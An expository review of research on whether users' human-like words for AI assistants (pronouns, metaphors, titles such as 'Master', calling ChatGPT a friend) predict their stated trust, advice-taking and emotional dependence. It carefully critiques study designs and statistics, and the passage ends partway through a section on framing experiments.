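*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations of users. All 1,485 participants came from the original 2,165, so it is not an independent replication. The voice again raised ratings of human-likeness and accuracy, by similar amounts in each generation. The pronoun "I" again had no detectable effect.

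The 2026 paper also analyzes the five scales separately. The voice raised ratings of how competent and human-like the system seemed, but had no detectable effect on ratings of how natural, lifelike or conscious it seemed. The first two effects were no longer significant once Cohn and colleagues adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender.

Age made more difference to human-likeness scores than the voice did. Participants aged 18 to 26 scored about 1.1 points below average, while the voice made a difference of about 0.5 points in this smaller sample. Those aged 58 to 77 found the system more human-like than average but its answers less accurate, so greater human-likeness did not always bring more trust in the information.

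Neither paper can show whether a voice leads to overreliance, because every answer was accurate to the best of the researchers' knowledge. The test of "I" was also mild. Participants saw the same opening phrase 20 times and may have stopped noticing it. An assistant that says "I understand how you feel" uses "I" to claim much more than one that says "Here's what I found".

### A chatbot with feminine verbs

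The menstrual-health chatbot in *Designing Around Stigma* used the Urdu word *karungi*, the feminine form of "I will do". The English phrase doesn't indicate the speaker's gender.

Thirteen women aged 18 to 22, from colleges in Lahore, used the chatbot on WhatsApp for two weeks and then gave interviews. One had hesitated to ask it personal questions because she didn't know whether it was male or female. She began asking them once she "found out that it was a female". Many women in Pakistan prefer a female gynecologist, for religious and family reasons, and she seems to have applied a similar standard to the chatbot.

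The feminine verb may have helped her feel comfortable asking the question, but she said that checking an answer convinced her to trust them. She looked one up on Google, found that it matched, and concluded that the others would be right too.

Five of the other women called the chatbot a machine, a robot or AI. One of them also greeted it with "peace be upon you" and told it "I give you 5 stars", although it had no rating feature. Another participant said that if you thank the chatbot, "it will say even nicer things". A system that responds warmly to thanks gives people a reason to keep thanking it, whether or not they believe it has a mind.

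This is a single clear case of a verb changing how someone used a chatbot, and the study had no masculine or neutral version of the chatbot for comparison. Three of the 13 women wrote to it only in English, where its verbs would not have shown gender.

### Comparing words across products

Because design shapes users' words, comparing words across products is partly comparing the products. Suppose 100 people use an assistant with a woman's name, and 80 call it "she". Another 100 use an assistant with a neutral name, and 20 call it "she". Users of the first follow 70 percent of its advice and users of the second 50 percent, perhaps because the second shows its sources and people check them. Within each product, people who say "she" follow as much advice as people who say "it".

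A researcher who pooled all 200 people would find that those who say "she" follow 66 percent of the advice on average and the others 54 percent. The 12-point gap comes entirely from differences between the products. Even users of the same product may encounter different designs. Two people with Siri may have chosen voices of different genders, and two people with the same chatbot may be writing to it in different languages, such as Urdu and English.

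Differences among users of the same product may still be informative. According to Cohn and colleagues, Purington and colleagues found that people who treated the Amazon Echo more socially, such as a friend or family member, were more likely to call it "she" or "Alexa" than "it" or "Echo". The name can't explain this difference, because the same name was available to all of them. However, the evidence for both the pronoun and the social treatment came from users' reviews, and someone who has just described Alexa as a friend is likely to write "she" in the next sentence.

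## Whether users' words predict the trust they report

Maria may call her assistant "she" only because it has a woman's name. The word could still help predict trust if people who talk this way trust their assistants more than other people do. To find out, researchers have to score both people's words and their trust, then compare the two across many people.

### Scoring the words

The oldest method is to count pronouns, by hand, as Purington and colleagues did, or with software, as Abercrombie and colleagues did. A human reader can recognize a joke, or notice that "she" is the reviewer's wife, but can read only a limited number of reviews.

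Researchers can also ask people for a metaphor, for example by having them complete the sentence "AI is like ...". Almost everyone answers, including people who would never post a review. But people may not talk that way unprompted.

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, automated the scoring with a language model trained to fill in missing words. Their program hides the name of the thing that a sentence is about, and the model estimates how probable each pronoun is in the gap. The score for the sentence is:

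A = log(P(he or she) / P(it))

Here P is probability and log is the natural logarithm. The original version also counts forms such as "him", "her" and "its". A positive score means a human pronoun fits the gap better than "it", and a negative score means the reverse.

For example, the sentence "Alexa knows what I like" becomes "___ knows what I like". If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.30, "she" 0.24 and "it" 0.06, the human pronouns add up to 0.54, which is nine times the probability of "it". A is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.2. For "Alexa needs a software update", the model might give "he" and "she" 0.02 between them and "it" 0.40, so the ratio is 0.05 and A is about −3.0. The score for a longer text is the average over its sentences, so a review made up of these two would score −0.4, even though the first strongly personifies Alexa.

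AnthroScore does not measure which pronoun the user chose for the assistant. If the program hides that pronoun, "she played the song" and "it played the song" get the same score. But other pronouns stay in the sentence. In an example from Darwin, the program hides "the tortoise" but leaves "he buries his head", which gives the model a strong hint. "Alexa said she was sorry" would probably score high partly because "she" stays in the sentence.

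A high score isn't good evidence that a writer believes the system has a mind, either. One high-scoring example in the paper is a sentence saying that large language models "don't actually think". *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied a yes/no version of the measure to research abstracts and found that 40 percent of those from December 2024 had at least one sentence scoring above 0. Few of the researchers who wrote them would say their algorithm has a mind, and most were probably using the ordinary verbs of their field, such as "learn".

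To check the measure, two of its developers read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and marked those that implied feelings, thoughts or human-like action. The sentences they marked were more likely to have above-average scores. But the average score was −3.28 among the 300 sentences picked at random and 1.32 among the 100 picked to include extreme scores, so the check doesn't show that 0 is the right cutoff between personifying sentences and others. The sentences were also full of academic language, which is quite different from how people talk about a speaker in their kitchen. Cheng and colleagues note that the measure may need further checks elsewhere.

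### What Americans compare AI to

The largest study linking such scores to trust is *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 12,933 Americans online between May 2023 and August 2024, roughly 1,000 in each of 12 months. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___" and then answered questions about their trust in AI and use of it. Removing unusable answers, including 276 that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, left 11,790 metaphors.

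A computer program grouped metaphors with similar meanings, and the researchers merged these groups by hand into 20 "dominant" metaphors. The most common were a tool such as a calculator (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) and a search engine (9 percent). Another 8 percent compared AI to an assistant, 3 percent to a teacher, 2 percent to a friend and 1 percent to a god. Fifty-seven people compared it to a thief.

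The researchers counted a metaphor as human-like if its AnthroScore was above 0. "AI is a teacher" qualifies because "he is a teacher" is more probable than "it is a teacher". Animal metaphors also scored fairly high, presumably because English speakers often call a dog "he" or "she". The measure therefore separates living things from lifeless ones as much as people from everything else.

For warmth and competence, the researchers used a language model to measure how close each metaphor was in meaning to lists of words associated with those qualities. This method is rough, and the metaphors it placed on the warm side include a gentle dog that might suddenly bite and an uncle who is right half the time.

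The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent in relative terms over the period, and average warmth rose by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent. The correlations with time were 0.80 for human-likeness and 0.62 for warmth, but each was calculated from only 12 monthly figures. Different people answered each month, so the study did not track changes in any one person's views. The share of participants who were white also fell, from about 74 percent in May 2023 to 63 percent in August 2024. Participants of color gave more human-like metaphors, so this shift may account for part of the rise in those metaphors.

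### Metaphors and trust in AI

The trust score combined people's agreement, from 1 to 5, with three statements: that AI will produce accurate output, that it will have a positive effect on most people, and that it will be safe and secure to use. A second score, for willingness to adopt AI, combined five answers from 1 to 7, including how willing people were to depend on AI's decisions and to share their feelings with it. Both scores are self-reported and don't measure behavior.

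Cheng and colleagues used regression, which estimates how well each of several measures predicts an outcome when the others stay the same. They added their predictors in three steps, and the table shows the variance explained (r²) after each, adjusted for the number of predictors.

| Predictors in the regression | Trust in AI | Willingness to adopt AI |
|---|---|---|
| Month of survey, frequency of AI use, gender, race and age | 0.12 | 0.10 |
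| The same, plus the 20 metaphors | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| The same, plus human-likeness, warmth and competence | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The study's main figures, 0.21 for trust and 0.18 for willingness to adopt AI, include every predictor in the table. More than half of each comes from who the participants were, when they answered and how often they used AI. All the measures the researchers extracted from participants' words together added 9 percentage points for trust and 8 for willingness to adopt AI.

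Human-likeness probably accounted for little of this. Each predictor ran from 0 to 1, and moving from the bottom to the top was associated with 1.26 more points of trust for warmth, 1.23 for competence and only 0.24 for human-likeness. For willingness to adopt, the figures were 1.68, 1.72 and 0.20. These numbers may exaggerate the difference, because they compare the coldest metaphor in the data with the warmest, and few metaphors are close to either extreme.

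Cheng and colleagues do not report how much variance human-likeness explains by itself, but it can be roughly estimated. If a quarter of the metaphors are human-like and trust scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 0.8, a difference of 0.24 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. Human-likeness would then explain a little under 2 percent of the variance in trust. The standard deviation is a guess, and the estimate does not account for any overlap with the other predictors.

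The kind of person users compared AI to mattered more than whether they compared it to a person. "Friend", "teacher" and "assistant" each predicted higher trust when the regression contained only the metaphors, but none of them did once it also included warmth and competence. People who compare AI to a friend seem to trust it more because the comparison implies warmth. A thief is also human-like, but "thief" predicted lower trust than any other metaphor, by 0.60 points in the full regression. "Library" isn't human-like, yet it predicted higher trust in the regression with only the metaphors.

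The "god" metaphor comes closest to authority projection, since people who chose it often described AI as all-knowing. It predicted slightly higher trust (0.16 points) and greater willingness to adopt AI (0.40 points), even after the researchers accounted for warmth and competence. The group had only 141 people, and not all of them admired AI. One person, whose answer mentioned "Godlike intelligence", compared AI to the biggest threat to human existence apart from nuclear weapons.

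Group differences also show that people who describe AI in more human-like terms don't always trust it more. Women and non-binary participants gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, while older participants gave more human-like metaphors than younger ones and trusted AI more.

Metaphors and trust ratings may be linked partly because both express the same opinion. Participants had to explain their metaphor, and one wrote that AI was like a trusted professor because it always had the right answer. That person would naturally go on to agree that AI produces accurate output. Participants also gave their metaphor before they rated their trust, so having just called AI a thief may have lowered some people's ratings.

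These were metaphors for AI in general, whereas Maria's "she" refers to one product. Someone who compares AI to a search engine may still call Alexa "she". The study shows that people's descriptions of AI help predict their trust in it, but it didn't test pronouns.

### Trust among owners of voice assistants

In *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, Seymour and Van Kleek (2021) surveyed 500 people in the United Kingdom about the assistants they owned. Their main results come from the 328 whose device ran Alexa.

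Participants rated how much they agreed with 15 statements about trust, such as that Alexa's information is as good as a professional's. Another 15 statements, adapted from a questionnaire about human relationships, measured how close they felt to Alexa. They also rated how well 30 traits described it, 20 of them human ("curious", "humble") and 10 robotic ("mechanical"). The researchers had removed pronouns from the relationship statements to avoid encouraging people to think of Alexa as a person. They didn't record which pronouns participants used, so the survey tests whether seeing Alexa as human-like is linked to trusting it, but not whether the words people use for Alexa are linked to their beliefs about it.

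Trust correlated at 0.31 with the human traits, 0.58 with closeness and 0.48 with trust in Amazon, which made the device. Squaring these correlations shows that the measures account for about 10, 34 and 23 percent of the variance in trust, respectively. Human-likeness was related to trust, but trust in Amazon was much more strongly related to it.

Estimates from the published correlations put the correlation between trust in Alexa and the human traits at about 0.18 among owners who trust Amazon equally, compared with 0.31 among all owners. Among owners who feel equally close to Alexa, it would be about 0.10. This second drop may occur because seeing Alexa as human-like makes people feel close to it, which then makes them trust it, or because some people simply like Alexa and so rate it highly on all three measures.

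General liking could easily have this effect, because several of the human traits are compliments. A satisfied owner might agree that Alexa is "friendly" and "organised" without thinking of it as a person. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a good overall impression raises ratings of specific qualities. Seymour and Van Kleek suggest that some underlying factor may have raised all three scores, but their data do not identify one.

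Even the closeness was fairly mild. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' agreement that they would get on with Alexa if it were a person averaged 4.3, just above the neutral midpoint, and their agreement that they felt guilty when they asked too much of it averaged 1.9.

Among the roughly 120 Google Assistant owners, the correlation between trust and the human traits was 0.20, too small to be statistically significant in a group of that size. Trust was significantly correlated with the *robotic* traits, at 0.24, whereas for Alexa that correlation was close to zero. This may be because some people trust an assistant for behaving like a machine. One of the trust statements was that the assistant responds the same way each time under the same conditions, which is an ordinary reason to trust a machine.

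### "She" for Alexa and "it" for Amazon's device

Interviews address the question about Maria more directly, because they record both the words people choose and what they were talking about. In *She's not listening they are*, Hertog and Fetterolf (2023) describe interviews with 16 childless American Alexa users in their twenties and thirties. Participants tended to say "she" and "her" when speaking well of Alexa, and "it" when connecting the device with Amazon.

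All the participants were worried about their personal data, and many were certain that Amazon was collecting it. Hertog and Fetterolf argue that participants dealt with this partly by treating Alexa as separate from the company, like a secretary who is not to blame for her employer. They could then trust Alexa enough to have it at home while still distrusting Amazon. Some were also resigned to losing their privacy. Others kept Alexa out of certain rooms or switched it off during certain conversations.

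If this interpretation is right, saying "she" is linked to trust both across people and across the same person's remarks. The same participant could sound trusting when asked about recipes and suspicious when asked about recordings. Who counted as a "she" speaker or an "it" speaker would therefore depend on the interviewer's questions, since more questions about Amazon would lead more people to say "it".

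The pronoun may also depend on the topic and have little to do with trust. When people talk about Amazon's data collection, they are usually talking about a product with a microphone, and "it" is the natural word for a product. An interviewer could test this by asking people what they dislike about Alexa's answers, which would prompt complaints about Alexa rather than Amazon. If people still said "she", the topic would explain the pronoun better than trust does.

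The interview and survey findings can both be true, even though people in the survey who trusted Amazon more also trusted Alexa more. If every owner rated Alexa two points above Amazon, all of them would be separating the assistant from the company, and the two ratings would still be perfectly correlated.

The trust described in these interviews was largely about privacy, whereas overreliance concerns trust that the assistant's answers are right. A person can trust Alexa's weather forecasts and still unplug it so it won't overhear an argument. The trust score in the metaphor study combined the two kinds of trust by averaging ratings of a statement about accuracy and one about safety and security.

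### Whether satisfaction comes first

People might personify an assistant because they are already pleased with it. Purington and colleagues found that Echo reviewers who personified the device more were more satisfied with it, even when the analysis accounted for technical problems. Seymour and Van Kleek cite research in which personification predicted satisfaction "even in failed interactions". Perhaps treating a device as a person makes its faults easier to forgive. But satisfaction isn't the same as trust, and people usually write reviews after they've decided whether they like a product.

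These invented figures show how satisfaction could produce the whole link. Of 100 reviewers, 80 like their speaker and 20 do not. Liking the speaker makes people more likely to say "she", so 60 percent of the satisfied reviewers say it, compared with 30 percent of the others. The word has no effect on anyone's satisfaction.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "she" | 48 | 6 | 89% |
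| Does not say "she" | 32 | 14 | 70% |

This table alone can't show whether personifying a speaker makes people happier with it. Allowing for technical problems helps a little, because a faulty speaker might make people both less satisfied and less inclined to say "she". But it doesn't account for reviewers who like the speaker for other reasons, such as its sound or price.

Reviews cannot show whether users' words predict more or less trust if nearly all the reviewers are satisfied. *Is it only about Partners and Servants?* (Querci and Monsurrò, 2021) analyzed 85 reviews of the Amazon Echo, all with four or five stars. Reviewers described the speaker as a partner, a servant or an affectionate caregiver, but the sample had no lower ratings for comparison. The reviews do show that satisfied customers can see a speaker as an inferior as well as a companion.

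Good experiences may lead users to describe an assistant as if it were a person. The older adults in Pradhan and colleagues' study were more inclined to describe Alexa as company when it responded well.

In Seymour and Van Kleek's survey, people who had bought their own Echo trusted it somewhat more than people who had received it as a gift or lived with the buyer (a correlation of 0.23). Some of this trust may have existed before they spoke to Alexa, since people seldom buy a product they distrust. But buying the device had almost no correlation with seeing it as human-like (0.03), so this prior trust doesn't explain why people who saw it as more human-like also trusted it more.

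How long people had owned Alexa was unrelated to how much they trusted it or how human-like they found it. This counts against the idea that trust and personification strengthen each other over months of use. However, the survey reached only current owners, so it may have missed people who lost trust in Alexa and stopped using it.

A better test would record new owners' words and trust in the first week and again some months later. If those who said "she" early on gained more trust than others who started with the same amount, the word would at least have come before the change in trust. If early trust predicted a later switch from "it" to "she", satisfaction would be the better explanation.

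## Whether users' words and beliefs predict following advice and dependence

People who personify their assistants may report more trust in them without following more of their advice. A user could say in a survey that she trusts her assistant and still check every train time it gives her. To find out whether these people follow more advice, researchers have to watch them make decisions or look for evidence of their decisions in their messages to a chatbot.

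### Advice about the populations of countries

Colombatto and colleagues gave 410 American adults 40 general knowledge questions each in July and August 2024. Each question asked which of two countries, for example Colombia or Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After answering, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. Before or after the task, they also rated ChatGPT on consciousness and 20 other mental capacities from 1 to 100. At the end, they said how much they trusted its advice.

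The advice really came from people who had answered the same questions earlier. This let the researchers control the advice and made it about as accurate as the participants' own first answers. The advice was right 62.5 percent of the time, and the first answers were right 62.7 percent of the time.

Participants disagreed with the advice on about 39 percent of questions and switched to it in 58 percent of those cases. Switching hardly improved their accuracy, and their final answers were right 63.1 percent of the time. Each question had two options, so either the participant or the advice was right in every disagreement, and the published averages imply that the advice was right in about half of them. Participants switched on roughly 22 of every 100 questions. About half of those switches corrected a mistake, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

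Switching often therefore showed that a participant was willing to defer, not that their judgment was good or bad. The experiment can't show whether some people were better than others at rejecting bad advice.

### Beliefs about consciousness, intelligence and feelings

Most participants saw little or no consciousness in ChatGPT. About 43 percent gave it the lowest possible rating, and the median rating was 6 out of 100.

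People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did not follow more of its advice. The correlation between the consciousness rating and the rate of switching was −0.10, so the rating accounts for about 1 percent of the variance. The true correlation could be slightly negative or zero. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers had decided to recruit more people after looking at data from the first 200, which makes an ordinary significance test less reliable. The Bayes factor for no correlation over a correlation in either direction was about 2, which is very weak evidence. But the Bayes factor for no correlation over a *positive* correlation was about 50, which is strong evidence against the idea that people who see more consciousness in ChatGPT follow more of its advice.

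One reason may be that the consciousness rating combines beliefs that are linked to advice-taking in opposite directions. Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience (the ability to feel). Among people who credited it with almost no feelings, each additional 10 points for intelligence went with a switching rate about 3 percentage points higher. One of these people who rated its intelligence at 80 would probably switch about 12 percentage points more often than one who rated it at 40, or roughly two more times over the task's 15 or so disagreements.

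People who credited ChatGPT with more feelings followed less of its advice. The coefficient was −1.04 for experience (the rating of feelings) and 0.31 for intelligence. The analysis allowed the effect of each rating to depend on the other, so the −1.04 probably describes people who think ChatGPT has hardly any intelligence. For someone who gave it an average intelligence rating, the published figures suggest a coefficient for experience of around −0.45, though rounding makes this estimate very rough.

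Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people see knowledge and memory as signs that an assistant will be accurate, but may see an emotional assistant as volatile or biased. The experiment doesn't show whether users' wording would reveal these beliefs, because participants rated ChatGPT on scales and the researchers didn't analyze how participants talked about it.

Use of "social AI" apps such as Replika, which offers an artificial companion, may explain part of the negative correlation. Frequent users of these apps rated ChatGPT as more conscious and followed less of its advice, which could by itself create a negative correlation between the two. Applying the rule from Höfler and colleagues to the published figures puts this correlation at roughly −0.06, which would be more than half of the observed one.

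Frequent users of Siri, Alexa and similar assistants followed more of the advice but did not rate ChatGPT as more conscious. How often people used chatbots such as ChatGPT had no clear relationship with either measure.

The task was impersonal, and participants lost nothing by getting an answer wrong. Colombatto and colleagues note that beliefs about an assistant's emotions may matter more when someone wants advice about a relationship or their mental health. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that people who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot may struggle to recognize when to doubt it. They also acknowledge that little direct evidence shows that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people easier to sway, and they cite the population task as a study in which perceived intelligence mattered more.

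### Why stated trust is a poor substitute for reliance

Unlike their decisions, participants' *stated* trust rose with the consciousness they saw in ChatGPT.

| | Correlation with consciousness rating | Correlation with switching to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in ChatGPT's advice in general | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Trust in its advice on the countries task | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Switching to the advice | −0.10 | |

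Suppose that belief in consciousness affects advice-taking only by raising trust. If all the relationships are straight lines, the correlation between the belief and advice-taking should equal the product of the two correlations along the way:

0.25 × 0.41 ≈ +0.10

The correlation between believing ChatGPT is conscious and following its advice was −0.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.20 to just below 0. A researcher who asked about trust but never tested behavior could easily have expected a positive correlation, because people who think ChatGPT is conscious trust it more, and people who trust it more follow more of its advice. That reasoning predicts a correlation of +0.10, which is outside the interval. Using trust on the task itself gives a prediction of 0.11 × 0.58, or about +0.06, which is also outside it.

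Two positive correlations don't guarantee that the third will be positive. The possible values for the third lie between these limits:

0.25 × 0.41 ± √((1 − 0.25²) × (1 − 0.41²))

This means the correlation between belief in consciousness and following advice could be anywhere from −0.78 to 0.99, so the two trust correlations are almost no help in estimating it. They would guarantee that it is positive only if their squares added up to more than 1, and they add up to 0.23.

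The same figures imply that, among people who reported the same general trust in ChatGPT, those who saw more consciousness in it followed less of its advice, with a correlation of about −0.23. Perhaps people mean different things by trust. Someone who is fond of ChatGPT may say they trust it and still prefer their own answer about Colombia's population. Another person may feel nothing for it but assume it has memorized the population of every country.

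The correlations between trust and switching may also be too high, because participants answered the trust questions at the end. Someone who had just taken ChatGPT's advice a dozen times might have felt obliged to say they trusted it. Correcting for this would make the chain's prediction smaller, but would make it negative only if the link between trust and advice-taking were itself negative.

Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier evidence that human-like features affect what people say about trust more than what they do, and that behavior depends more on how accurate the advice is. The studies of Americans' metaphors for AI and of Alexa owners measured only what people said, so they help show who reports trusting an assistant, but researchers can't use that reported trust to measure reliance.

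### Users who call Claude "Master"

Conversations about personal problems are more likely than a quiz to show what happens when users defer to a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. One Claude model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as technical requests. Another rated the remaining 110,233 on several scales, including authority projection. The table shows the levels of authority projection and their approximate frequencies, taken from Anthropic's summary of the research.

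| Level | How the user treats Claude | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | As an authority in a particular field, now and then | "you're the expert on this" | 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | As having better judgment than their own, regularly | "you know better than me" | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | As a sovereign, parent or god | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,800 |

The scale counts only explicit statements that rank Claude above the user. Someone who carries out all of Claude's suggestions without question doesn't count unless they also say something of this kind. Thanks, politeness, and instructions such as "you are an expert lawyer", which people use to get a certain style of answer, don't count either. The scale therefore excludes most of the personifying language that Maria uses.

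In conversations the model rated severe, users gave Claude titles such as "Master", "mistress", "daddy", "owner" and "guru". Some described themselves as its servant, pet or property, and asked permission to eat or sleep. In moderate cases, users chose titles such as "Sensei" and "boss", and many still argued with Claude or corrected its mistakes.

Severe cases were about twice as common as moderate ones, whereas on the other scales the severe level was the rarest. This is possibly because a title such as "Master" can be enough for a conversation to be rated severe, regardless of how much the user defers in practice.

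Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 of the conversations by the role the user gave Claude. The most common role was an expert, mentor or adviser. The second was a subordinate, with users wanting Claude to call them "Master" or act as their servant. This is the opposite of authority projection. The remaining roles, in descending order, were an owner or master, a spiritual or divine figure, and a parent or partner.

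### Whether deferential words predict harm

The researchers also rated whether each conversation could lead the user to believe something false, adopt Claude's moral judgments or hand over a personal decision. If the risk was at least moderate, they looked for signs that one of these had happened. For example, some users sent a romantic interest a message Claude had written, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

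Conversations with more authority projection tended to carry more of these risks. Among the risky conversations, those with more authority projection also showed signs of actual harm more often. The researchers also examined users' emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it and personal vulnerability. Of the four features, authority projection and attachment were most strongly associated with signs of harm.

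These findings connect what users say to an assistant with what happens to them, which the population task could not do. But the same model rated both the words and the outcomes, using the same transcript. If a user wrote "You know better than me, so I sent him exactly what you wrote, and now I regret it", that one sentence could raise the scores for authority projection, for handing over a decision and for harm. The definitions also overlap. The researchers give "I only trust your ethical guidance" as an example of severe dependence on Claude's moral judgment, but it would also be a fairly good example of authority projection. A stronger test would have one rater see only how users describe Claude and another see only what they did.

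The researchers could detect harm only if a user mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who calls Claude "Master" may be more likely to return and admit a mistake than someone who treats it like a search engine. The researchers would then find more harm to the first user even if both were harmed equally. Long conversations could create a similar bias, because they give users more opportunities both to defer to Claude and to express regret.

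Some of what was counted as authority projection was insincere or wasn't authority projection at all. The model had instructions not to count users who placed themselves above Claude, yet this was the second most common role in the 539 conversations. Other users were role-playing. In 15 to 20 cases, phrases like "Problem solved, my master" appeared in computer code or in Claude's own replies.

Sharma and colleagues checked the model's ratings against a human reader's on 50 conversations, using all seven of the main scales. The two agreed exactly in 74 percent of cases and were within one level of each other in 96 percent. Authority projection was among the scales with the best agreement. However, the researchers deliberately included many severe cases in this sample. Such cases are so rare in ordinary use that even a low rate of false alarms would inflate the count considerably. If the model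 wrongly rated one conversation in 10,000 as severe, it would produce 150 false cases in 1.5 million conversations, and it rated only about 390 as severe in total.

Signs of actual harm were also rare. About 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720) showed a user adopting a false belief, and 0.018 percent (roughly 270) showed a user taking an action that seemed to conflict with their values. Only some of these conversations can have involved authority projection. The true number of harmed users is probably higher, since many would never tell Claude they had been harmed.

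Even if the link is real, deferential words may not cause the harm, because a personal crisis could lead someone both to defer to Claude and to make decisions they regret. Deference is also not always a mistake, as Sharma and colleagues point out with the example of patients who defer to their doctors.

As a warning sign, this language would miss nearly everyone who hands personal decisions to Claude. The researchers found 13,172 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of users doing so. Even if these included all 539 conversations the researchers sorted by role, those 539 would make up only 4 percent. The other users typically asked questions such as "what should I do?", which don't imply that Claude ranks above them.

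The scale for attachment comes closer to everyday personifying language. Users at its mild level have begun to think of Claude as a friend and look forward to talking to it. Some at its severe level have named it and celebrate anniversaries with it. In one group of severe cases, more than half said the relationship was real and not role-play. This makes it harder to dismiss their words as a joke, but the link between attachment and harm depends on the same model reading the same transcripts.

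### Calling ChatGPT a friend

Dependence is different from overreliance. A person may feel unable to get through the day without a chatbot and still notice when it gets a train time wrong, while another may accept every train time it gives and not mind when it is unavailable.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) examined emotional dependence in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They used a language model to search ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion, without anyone reading them. They could compare the results with survey answers for around 400 users.

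Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of loneliness, problematic use or dependence. They also expressed affection and attributed human qualities to ChatGPT more often. This fits earlier evidence from Echo Dot owners that calling an assistant a friend reflects its role in someone's life more than a belief that it has a mind. The comparison includes only people who chose to answer the survey, and it doesn't show whether they accepted wrong answers.

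The way the researchers detected personifying language also creates a link between such language and distress. The program looked for personifying language only in conversations it had already flagged for something such as loneliness or dependence, and counted all the others as having none. If Maria told ChatGPT that it was kind while it was fixing her spreadsheet, the program would probably miss the remark. Skipping the other conversations saved computing time, but we can't tell from the counts how often people personify ChatGPT when they are content. The link between calling ChatGPT a friend and showing signs of dependence doesn't have this problem, because everyone surveyed was asked about friendship.

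Phang and colleagues also compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with its heaviest users. The heaviest users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not. Dohnány and colleagues write that the most intensive users were more likely to see ChatGPT as a friend and were worse off psychologically and socially. But Phang and colleagues' main measures of well-being came from separate participants in a trial.

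### A four-week trial

The trial recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed it. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to typed conversations, a professional and emotionally distant voice, or a more engaging voice. They also assigned some people personal topics, such as a treasured memory, and others practical ones, such as budgeting.

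The people who spent the most time with ChatGPT reported increases in emotional dependence and problematic use, and they socialized less. Their conversations also contained more emotional language. This is consistent with frequent use affecting both how people talk to an assistant and how much they depend on it. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, so dependence could have led to more use. Participants' emotional state at the start also influenced both how they used ChatGPT and how they felt at the end.

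The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the distant one, but users did not express more emotion in response. A warmer assistant therefore doesn't necessarily prompt warmer language from its users, even though people copy an assistant's words in other settings.

Among people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, those who used either voice reported less emotional dependence than those who typed, even though one might expect a human-like cue such as voice to increase it. However, comparing people with equal usage partly undoes the benefit of random assignment. If a pleasant voice encourages some people to talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them more dependent, the comparison leaves out that effect.

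Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users of the voice mode outside the trial for up to three months. Most users' emotional language stayed level or declined over that time, while a small group's increased. If dependence gradually led people to treat ChatGPT as a person, emotional language should have become more common. However, the researchers chose users who had talked to ChatGPT an unusual amount on a particular day, so some of the decline may have been a return to normal.

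### Pronouns and accepted mistakes

None of these studies links a user's choice of "she" or "it" to reliance. Colombatto and colleagues measured beliefs, Sharma and colleagues looked for statements of deference and attachment, and Phang and colleagues looked for emotional language.

Chat logs also reveal little about which pronouns people use for an assistant, because people call it "you" when they talk to it. They say "she" when they talk about it to someone else, as in the reviews and interviews described earlier. But a review seldom shows whether its writer followed the assistant's advice or whether the advice was right. Researchers have therefore mostly counted pronouns and observed decisions in different people.

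A small change to the population task would let researchers measure pronoun use and advice-following in the same people. Before the first question, participants could describe a recent conversation with their usual assistant, and the researchers could count the pronouns. The advice would then appear under that assistant's name, with its accuracy set in advance, so that the researchers could separate switches that improved an answer from switches that made it worse. They would compare only people who use the same assistant with the same settings, because the product's name and voice could otherwise create a link between pronouns and switching.

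Such a study would have to be large. Colombatto and colleagues calculated that 193 participants would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. Detecting a correlation of 0.10, the size of the link they found for consciousness, would take nearly 800 participants.

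## Experiments that change a system's name or description

Framing experiments randomly assign people to read different names or descriptions of a system. They come closer to showing whether calling an assistant "she" makes someone trust it more, which even a large survey couldn't show. If words create trust, people who read a human-like name or description should trust the system more than people who read a plain one. Some experiments have found effects and others have not, but they differ in what they changed, whether participants used the system, and whether they measured trust.

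### A name, a gender and a voice at once

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third had the same self-driving car, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female, and played recordings of a human voice reading much the same script.

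After a six-minute drive, participants rated how smart the car was, how well it could sense, anticipate and plan, and how much they trusted it. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash that the researchers had made almost unavoidable. The researchers reasoned that people who trust a car will stay calmer, so they recorded heart rates and had students rate from video how startled each person looked.

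| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust reported on the questionnaire | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |

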